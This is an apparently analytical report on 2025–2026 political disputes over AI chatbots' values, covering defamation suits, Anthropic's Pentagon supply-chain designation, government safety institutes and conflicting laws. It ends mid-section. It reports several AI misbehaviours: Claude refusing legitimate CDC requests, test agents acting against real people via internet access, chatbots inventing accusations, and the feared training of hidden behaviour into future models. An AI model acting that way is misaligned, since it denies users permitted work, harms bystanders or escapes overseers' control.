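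In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an inquiry into chatbots' answers to a single question, which asked them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He complained that several chatbots had put Trump last. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested that such answers might violate the state's consumer protection law, and demanded records of how the companies shaped their chatbots' output. Microsoft received a letter although its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

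Bailey's legal theory was weak. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and his question forced a choice, as do the political quizzes that researchers have criticised. He left office for the FBI that September. No company is publicly known to have changed a chatbot in response.

### False accusations against Starbuck and Blackburn

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. At the time, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Meta claimed progress on accuracy and bias but did not identify any specific change Starbuck had brought about.

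The settlement treated a factual error and ideological bias as the same problem. A developer can correct an error about whether Starbuck was at the Capitol without deciding what a politically neutral answer would be. But a job advising on ideological bias gives him influence over much more than the correction of that error.

Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that Google's AI tools had produced between August and October, including accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg, and he accused the company of producing them deliberately. In ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson replied that most of the allegations concerned Bard, an older chatbot, that the company had addressed them in 2023, and that anyone creative enough can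 prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading. The 22 listed statements all date from after Google merged Bard into Gemini, so the point about Bard does not answer them.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged that other people received the statements, that they had harmed him, or that Google had acted with "actual malice". Public figures in the United States must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Google did not argue that the statements were true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage Delaware's courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly win, so Adams took the allegations as true without finding that they were.

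Some of those allegations came from Google's chatbot, which had told Starbuck that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disliked. Google pointed out that it was odd to trust these claims from a program accused of constantly making things up. Adams left that argument for later. Starbuck has a better argument, which is that he warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. His lawyers can now seek internal records of how Google responded to these warnings. Other developers have a reason to track complaints about false statements, whatever their models' politics.

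In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google CEO Sundar Pichai that Gemma, a family of models Google offers to developers, had invented a rape accusation against her. She called the answer defamation, alleged a pattern of bias against conservatives, and told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers, and it kept the model available to developers through its API. The removal limited who could easily use the model but did not change its values or its tendency to invent things.

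### Democratic objections to Grok

Democrats also argued that a model's expressed values made it unfit for government work. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, about a Pentagon agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. She cited Grok's antisemitic posts from that July and asked how xAI had won the work and what safeguards the Pentagon had. Hegseth kept the agreement, and in January 2026 he announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

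Warren had a stronger factual basis than Bailey, because xAI itself had called the posts horrific. But she belonged to the minority party and was writing to a customer that wanted the product.

### Anthropic before the designation

The longest fight of this kind began as an argument about lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to get regulations that would suit it, and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through laws in Democratic states. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month with a list of the company's government work, including a Pentagon agreement the same size as xAI's. He noted that a California safety law Anthropic supported exempted smaller companies, and cited outside research that found Claude no more biased than its rivals. Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness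 three weeks later.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

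In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, if an agency lawfully bought the location records of millions of phones and asked Claude to work out who attends which church, the Pentagon could call that a lawful use while Anthropic could call it mass surveillance.

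According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide unclear cases.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, had already linked usage restrictions to political bias. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, then immediately demanded models without restrictive usage policies.

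### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

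At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. After this announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March.

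### The government's argument about control

The government argued that it could not safely depend on Anthropic as a supplier. At first, Michael claimed that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot do either once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, and that it cannot see how people use the model there. The government did not dispute this evidence and instead made a narrower claim about future versions.

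Anthropic trains each new Claude model separately, and outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights what it was trained to do. Anthropic could therefore train the next one to act secretly on the company's "moral and policy judgments". The government said it had reason to distrust Anthropic because the company had refused lawful uses and one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Michael added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission each time. The government argued that declining to buy Claude would not remove the risk, because Claude also reaches the military inside other contractors' products.

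*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument does not depend on proof of sabotage. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and voters can remove a government but not a company's executives.

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon's testing before deployment might miss a hidden change, which supports the government's technical premise. But such testing could equally miss changes to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case against Anthropic in particular rests on the inference that a company that openly refuses a contract term is more likely to tamper in secret. Anthropic had also offered to help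 the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

### Anthropic's argument about retaliation

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking. The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from government retaliation for their speech, and military AI is clearly a matter of public concern. To win, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without that speech.

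Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials' conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

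The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation, and the order of events partly supports this. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract term. Because Amodei's public statement was also the refusal, its timing cannot show whether Hegseth was punishing the refusal or the decision to make it public. Lin answered that the limits had caused no alarm for two years and that Hegseth made the threat only after the dispute had reached the press.

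The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation. A worry about tampered military software might justify removing Claude from military systems, but it does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a defense contractor could not buy it for unrelated work.

### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

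| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, the ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under a law on defense purchasing |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to pause the second designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules that the measures were unlawful retaliation and that the first designation was illegal |
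| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

The conflict arises partly because the two laws differ. The defense purchasing law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a stubborn supplier is not an adversary. The 2018 law covers a risk from any person. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions and that Lin's ruling did not undermine the second.

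The judges also differed over how far to trust the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported their remarks at the May hearing. Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

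Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) quotes the judges' conclusion that Hegseth had not violated any limit in the 2018 law "or the Constitution". The two courts therefore disagree about more than the wording of two statutes.

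On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, shares part of this concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

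The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Going into December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with many civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with defense contractors.

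### Two meanings of "woke"

Trump's complaint about woke AI in July 2025 was about what models say, but when he called Anthropic woke in February 2026, he was objecting to the uses it would not permit. A company can change its model's answers without changing the uses it permits, and vice versa. If Anthropic had trained Claude to give conservative answers on abortion and taxes, its Pentagon contract would still have contained the two limits on use. Those limits were contract terms, not part of the model, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

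The two can overlap, because a developer can also train a model to refuse a use. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government feared this kind of behaviour in a future model, but the cause here was a safeguard meant for the general public, and nobody at the agency is on record as suspecting malice.

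Treating a limit on use as a political opinion hinders safety work because better test results can no longer settle the argument. Whether Claude can tell soldiers from civilians reliably enough to fire without a human is largely a question of fact, and the Pentagon already tests each new model before using it. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail. Hegseth publicly responded by calling them "Silicon Valley ideology".

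Developers also have a reason to keep such warnings to themselves, since the government's actions could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that those actions would chill professional debate about the catastrophic misuse of AI, though this was a prediction by people who sympathised with Anthropic.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, had helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about them. After Trump's post, the agency issued stop-work orders to the company. The orders may have directly stopped some safety work, but Lin does not specify which projects they covered, and she had blocked the measures within a month.

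The confusion can also mislead people who defend safety work. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is based partly on a view about what a democracy should allow, and better engineering can't prove that view right. Someone who rejects it and thinks Congress should set such limits can still care about whether weapons are reliable.

Anthropic's work on political neutrality did not protect the company in this dispute. The purchasing templates that Harper described in October 2026 deal with truthful and neutral answers, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude even if the model met every condition in them.

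## Whether the fights slowed or split safety work

The stop-work orders that America's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic in early 2026 may have held up some safety work for about a month. Most of the figures that could show a wider slowdown cover the American and British government institutes. They show that the American institute was short of money from the start and has published little, but has kept testing.

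### Staff, money and published tests

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the US centre's fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. The first of those budgets came under Biden, so the centre was short of money before Trump's officials took charge of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

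NIST dismissed far fewer people than its employees had feared in February 2025. In March, Axios (2025) reported that the agency had let go 73 probationary employees, compared with the expected 497. Of the 73, 42 worked in the offices that subsidise semiconductor production, and none were technical staff.

CAISI continued testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

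The centre has published only a few of its evaluations. The table counts full reports on named models. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking could date from late 2025 or early 2026, so two cells show a range.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's funding (fiscal year) | Unknown | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| US centre's staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
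| UK AISI's funding | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Almost six times the US centre's |
| Developers with US testing agreements | Unknown | 2 | Unknown | 5 |
| US centre's published model evaluations | Unknown | 2, both of American models | 1 or 2, all of Chinese models | 3 or 4, all of Chinese models |
| Notable gaps between those evaluations | Unknown | Unknown | About nine months, ending on 30 September | More than four months, from 23 July |
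| Pauses in UK AISI's testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Highest-risk cyber tests, from August to about 1 October |
| Developers' safety publications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The change of government, the threatened dismissals and the centre's renaming all happened in the 2025 gap between the two evaluations, and any of them could have delayed a report. Staff still published a second draft of the centre's guidelines and an article on AI agents during the gap, according to NIST's list of the centre's output.

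The gap in 2026 followed the reported June order to stop publishing findings on leading models. The centre still published two reports in July, on GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, which makes it more likely that the order covered only American ones. The centre has also continued to publish on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon.

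Britain's AISI paused its riskiest tests because of an incident during testing, not because of politics. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in a cyber test had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute kept the riskiest tests paused until it had tightened access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Someone who saw only the dates might have blamed the pause on the institute's new name or priorities.

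The last row of the table is the most serious gap. If companies dropped or delayed safety research because they feared a political attack, the government figures would not show it.

### Rival causes

General cuts to the federal workforce explain the 2025 dismissals better than a fight over values does. More than half of the people NIST let go worked on semiconductors, and critics had not called chip subsidies woke. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, also reported that overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027.

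Opposition to regulation is harder to separate from the argument about values, because Trump's officials combined the two. When Lutnick renamed the centre, he complained about "censorship and regulations". But an administration opposed to regulation would have had reason to revoke Biden's order, which imposed reporting duties, even if every chatbot had been neutral. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's primary role stayed more or less the same.

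Much of the centre's work now concerns competition with China. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including tracking the rivalry with China, protecting American AI from adversaries and helping other countries adopt American AI. The list does not mention bias or political neutrality. All five evaluations the centre is known to have published since it was renamed are of Chinese models.

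Commercial pressure matters because both institutes depend on the companies they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models and that its pre-release access has been under threat. A developer racing a competitor has a reason to shorten outside testing, regardless of its politics.

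The best evidence that a values fight slowed the US centre is the turnover in its leadership. According to Transformer, the director whom the White House removed in April 2026 was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic was part of the reason. Burns had been in the job for four days. Trump had called Anthropic woke two months earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the later departure of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, abrupt.

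Without a lasting director, the centre probably hired more slowly and had less say in other people's decisions. Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved in June's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, although it seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline. Still, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was mainly about lobbying and military use, so Burns's removal is weak evidence about the effects of disputes over what a chatbot should say.

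### Without a dispute over values

A Republican administration that took office in 2025 with the same views on regulation, spending and China, but no complaint about woke AI, would probably still have revoked Biden's order and directed the centre to focus on Chinese models. Congress would probably have given the centre about the same $10 million. The secrecy of June 2026 would probably have happened too, because it arose from worries about cyberattacks.

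Such an administration would have had much less reason to order the deletions from NIST's research agreement and risk guide. It would not have needed Executive Order 14319, and Burns might have kept his job.

Britain's Labour government also turned UK AISI away from work on bias, without a campaign against woke AI. American safety work might therefore have narrowed somewhat towards security even without the political fight. This comparison is much weaker if British ministers were following Trump's lead, since the American fight would then have caused both changes.

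Work on bias and misinformation therefore lost official support largely because of the dispute over values. It is unknown how much research stopped as a result, because universities could continue with other funding and nobody has published how many federal staff changed subject.

Security testing has gained support from both parties. The House science committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law, and Roll Call reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current appropriation. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could use more resources.

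There are also signs of weakness. According to Transformer, the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. Britain's larger staff could explain the difference, as could secrecy, because the American agreements allow testing in classified settings. A former Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that seeing less of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous later. Because the warning concerns the longer term, figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether it was right.

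### Conflicting laws

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the clearest American candidate for a split in safety work. Algorithmic discrimination means AI output that leads to unlawful disadvantages for people because of traits such as race or sex. The law put duties on developers and on businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's, claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended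 on the courts and Congress.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a model to shortlist applicants, and it picks 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The employer finds that the model marks applicants down for career gaps.

If those gaps do not predict how well someone does the job, removing them makes the shortlist fairer and more accurate, and Trump's objection fails. If they do predict performance, removing them makes the shortlist somewhat less accurate, and the objection has some merit. Even then, the employer has changed how it chooses people and has not made the model state anything false. Trump's claim is strongest against a law that requires equal results regardless of the evidence, but Colorado's law required reasonable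 care to prevent unlawful discrimination.

Colorado repealed its AI Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focused less on the technology and more on its real-world outcomes. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold after xAI challenged the old law in court in April. The attorney general has proposed detailed rules, which also cover chatbots. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups want him to revise the rules, partly because they may conflict with existing laws.

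The federal campaign continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a federal proposal in July that still named the Colorado law, two months after the state had scrapped it. CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found other states regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning.

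The European Union's AI Act does not require chatbots to be politically neutral. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. It also requires data for AI used in hiring to be checked for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties. The US government objects mostly to the regulatory burden. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the US centre's tasks.

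China makes the most direct demand about values. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion of the state. They also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other traits, so Western progressives are not alone in wanting to ban biased output. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a bank of sensitive but permitted ones. The second figure limits over-refusal, which American companies were also trying to reduce that year.

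### One chatbot in four places

Imagine that a company offers one chatbot to an employer in Denver, a federal agency in Washington, and the public in Berlin and Shanghai.

American and Chinese rules are split over how a chatbot should answer a user who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. In Washington, the GSA's contract clause calls for reasonable efforts to give a factual and accurate answer, so the chatbot should explain that soldiers killed civilians, and a refusal could count against the company. In Shanghai, that explanation would break the rules, and a refusal is much safer.

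Under Colorado's new law, the employer in Denver who asks a chatbot for a shortlist of applicants has to pay attention to who gets the jobs. An employer in Berlin will have similar concerns, because European law has long banned discrimination in hiring. Neither place requires the chatbot to hold an opinion about diversity, and the October version of the GSA's clause doesn't forbid a check for unequal results. Most of this conflict is in the wording of the rules rather than in practice, or was in earlier drafts.

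Then someone asks for help in making a nerve agent. All four governments want the chatbot to refuse.

| Layer | Can it differ by place? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Hardly, since a different selection means training another model |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, but the company must train and test each regional version |
| System prompt | Yes, at little cost |
| Output filters | Yes, at little cost |
| Disclosures and bias reports | Yes |
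| Tests for weapons and cyberattack abilities | The tests of the model itself can be shared, but each set of safeguards needs its own check |

The company can therefore turn on a filter for Tiananmen in Shanghai and leave it off everywhere else, without separate science or even a separate model. But each local prompt needs testing, because a few lines of prompt can do a lot of damage, as happened with Grok. Staff who test four versions have less time for other work, so a split can also cause a slowdown.

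If a developer complies with a Chinese rule by changing a model's training, the rule may also affect the model's answers in other countries. Filters do not remove what a model has learned, and anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking and run them without the developer's filters. Its answers agreed with more of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English.

The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The market had split before the fight over "woke AI" reached Washington, for largely unrelated reasons.

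### Evidence of continued cooperation

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

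A change of government in London or Washington would not alter those counts. The institutes also agreed that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks, a finding that involves more judgment. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still named the US centre as a partner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes, often with British help.

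Developers also cooperate, although the record shows them working with governments more than with each other. Five American rivals have agreed to let the US centre test their models, including Musk's xAI and Anthropic, which are at opposite ends of the argument about woke AI. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating as soon as it decided that the arrangement was too burdensome.

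The public is less divided over safety than the fight over chatbots' politics might suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The Republican majority is thin, given a margin of error of 2.9 points overall and more for a single party.

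The two parties agree more closely on priorities. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. They differed over competing with China and environmental harm. Climate change was one of the three topics the White House told NIST to delete from its guide, so at least one deletion concerned an issue that divided voters.

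None of the priorities in the published results concerns chatbots' political opinions. The poll is good evidence that voters of both parties want AI kept under control, but not that they would agree on what a controlled AI should say about abortion. Voters also don't trust either party much on AI. Twenty-three percent expected the Democrats to handle it better, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

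### Verdicts on redirecting, slowing and splitting

The fights redirected the American government's safety work, a conclusion that deserves high confidence because officials named the topics they wanted removed, those topics matched the earlier complaints, and no rival cause explains the choice as well. Developers probably moved little effort, but confidence in that conclusion should be only moderate because they have not published staff numbers or costs.

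The fights probably slowed security testing slightly by adding to the turmoil at the top of the US centre, but confidence in this is low. A large slowdown is unlikely, since the centre's funding held steady and it gained three more developers. Official work on bias and misinformation very probably shrank, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Governments now make incompatible demands about how models answer contested questions, above all in China and the United States (high confidence). The American fights caused only a small part of this. The conflict between Colorado and the federal government has eased since the state rewrote its law and the GSA dropped its ban on ideological judgments, but the state's new rules are unfinished and could revive it. Britain and the United States still share tests for cyberattacks. The fights have not split that work (moderate confidence). There is less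 evidence on whether they have split work on biological risks, because the recent joint report from the two countries' institutes covers only cyberattacks.

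## What the episodes show about alignment and natural science

British and American testers can agree on how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed, even while politicians in both countries argue about what a fair chatbot would say. This contrast is relevant to the claim that the record of natural science is a poor guide to whether alignment will succeed.

### The argument from contested targets

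The argument has five steps:

1. Natural science aims at a fixed target, such as the structure of a protein.
2. Alignment needs a target that somebody chooses. "Behaving as people intend" means little until someone says which people and which intentions.
3. People with the power to change that choice disagree about it.
4. Their disagreement reshapes safety programs.
5. Success rates from natural science may therefore mislead as forecasts for alignment.

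Suppose a forecaster finds that researchers solved 60 of 100 well-defined scientific problems within 30 years (an invented figure) and so gives alignment a 60 percent chance. The forecaster is assuming that the standard for success will stay the same for all 30 years. If a new government replaces it in year 10, some of the earlier work no longer counts as progress. The forecast could also be too pessimistic, because the people who choose alignment's target can choose an easier one, whereas a biochemist can choose an easier protein but can't change which structure is correct. Anthropic, for example, considered achievability when it decided what its political test should measure.

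The fights over model values bear mainly on the fourth step of the argument. They also leave little doubt about the third, but they provide no success rates with which to check the fifth. The fourth step supports the conclusion only if a dispute over the target affects a program in ways that politics does not affect other research, and politicians have also fought over research with fixed targets.

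### Gun violence and stem cell research

In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* points out that this wording did not forbid research. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injuries, and the agency stopped the work. By 2011 Congress had placed a similar restriction on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

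Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, measured American gun violence studies as a share of all publications in the relevant fields. The share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996, showed no clear trend until 2002, and then fell by about 8 percent a year until 2011, a total drop of more than half. Chien and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to limited federal funding. Other causes must have mattered too, because the share began growing by 20 percent a year after 2011, well before Congress agreed to restore the funding (Schumaker, 2019, *Congress agrees on historic deal to fund $25 million*).

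The restrictions probably changed what the field studied as well as slowing it. The National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, continued to pay for gun studies throughout. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, compared federally funded studies from 1985 to 2022 by funder. Suicide was a subject of 57 percent of the studies funded by health agencies, but only 7 percent of those funded by the National Institute of Justice. Two decades with little health funding would therefore have tended to move research away from suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths.

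Politics can slow and redirect research whose central questions have fixed answers. Control of Congress does not affect whether locking up a gun lowers a child's risk of being shot. The restrictions changed who had the money and permission to find out, and researchers could return to the same questions when funding resumed. The CDC has funded 34 projects since 2020, according to its *Funded Research* page.

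The goal of gun research was also partly in dispute. Jay Dickey, the Republican congressman behind the 1996 restriction, and Mark Rosenberg, then head of the CDC's injury centre, later became friends. In *Statement of Jay Dickey and Mark Rosenberg*, Dickey and Rosenberg (2016) recalled that conservatives had thought the research was aimed at gun control, not gun violence. NRA-ILA (2020), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, still complained that much of the research was designed to blame guns. Dickey and Rosenberg wanted Congress to write two goals into law, protecting the rights of law-abiding owners and reducing gun violence. A study showing that a ban saves lives would serve the second goal but might be useless for the first.

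When the funding resumed, NIH said research proposals had to be "ideologically and politically unbiased", a condition much like the one Trump later set for AI models. Researchers also had to share their data and register their plans in advance. A reviewer can check whether a team did those two things without first deciding what an unbiased study of guns would look like.

The fight over stem cells was about research methods. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines, because making new ones destroyed embryos. Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion in state money on stem cell research, and President Barack Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009. Throughout these years, scientists on either side of the moral question could test an embryonic stem cell the same way, by checking whether it could develop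 into all the main kinds of tissue in the body. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan reprogrammed adult mouse cells into a similar state without using embryos, which eventually let researchers avoid much of the dispute.

### Psychiatry's 1973 decision

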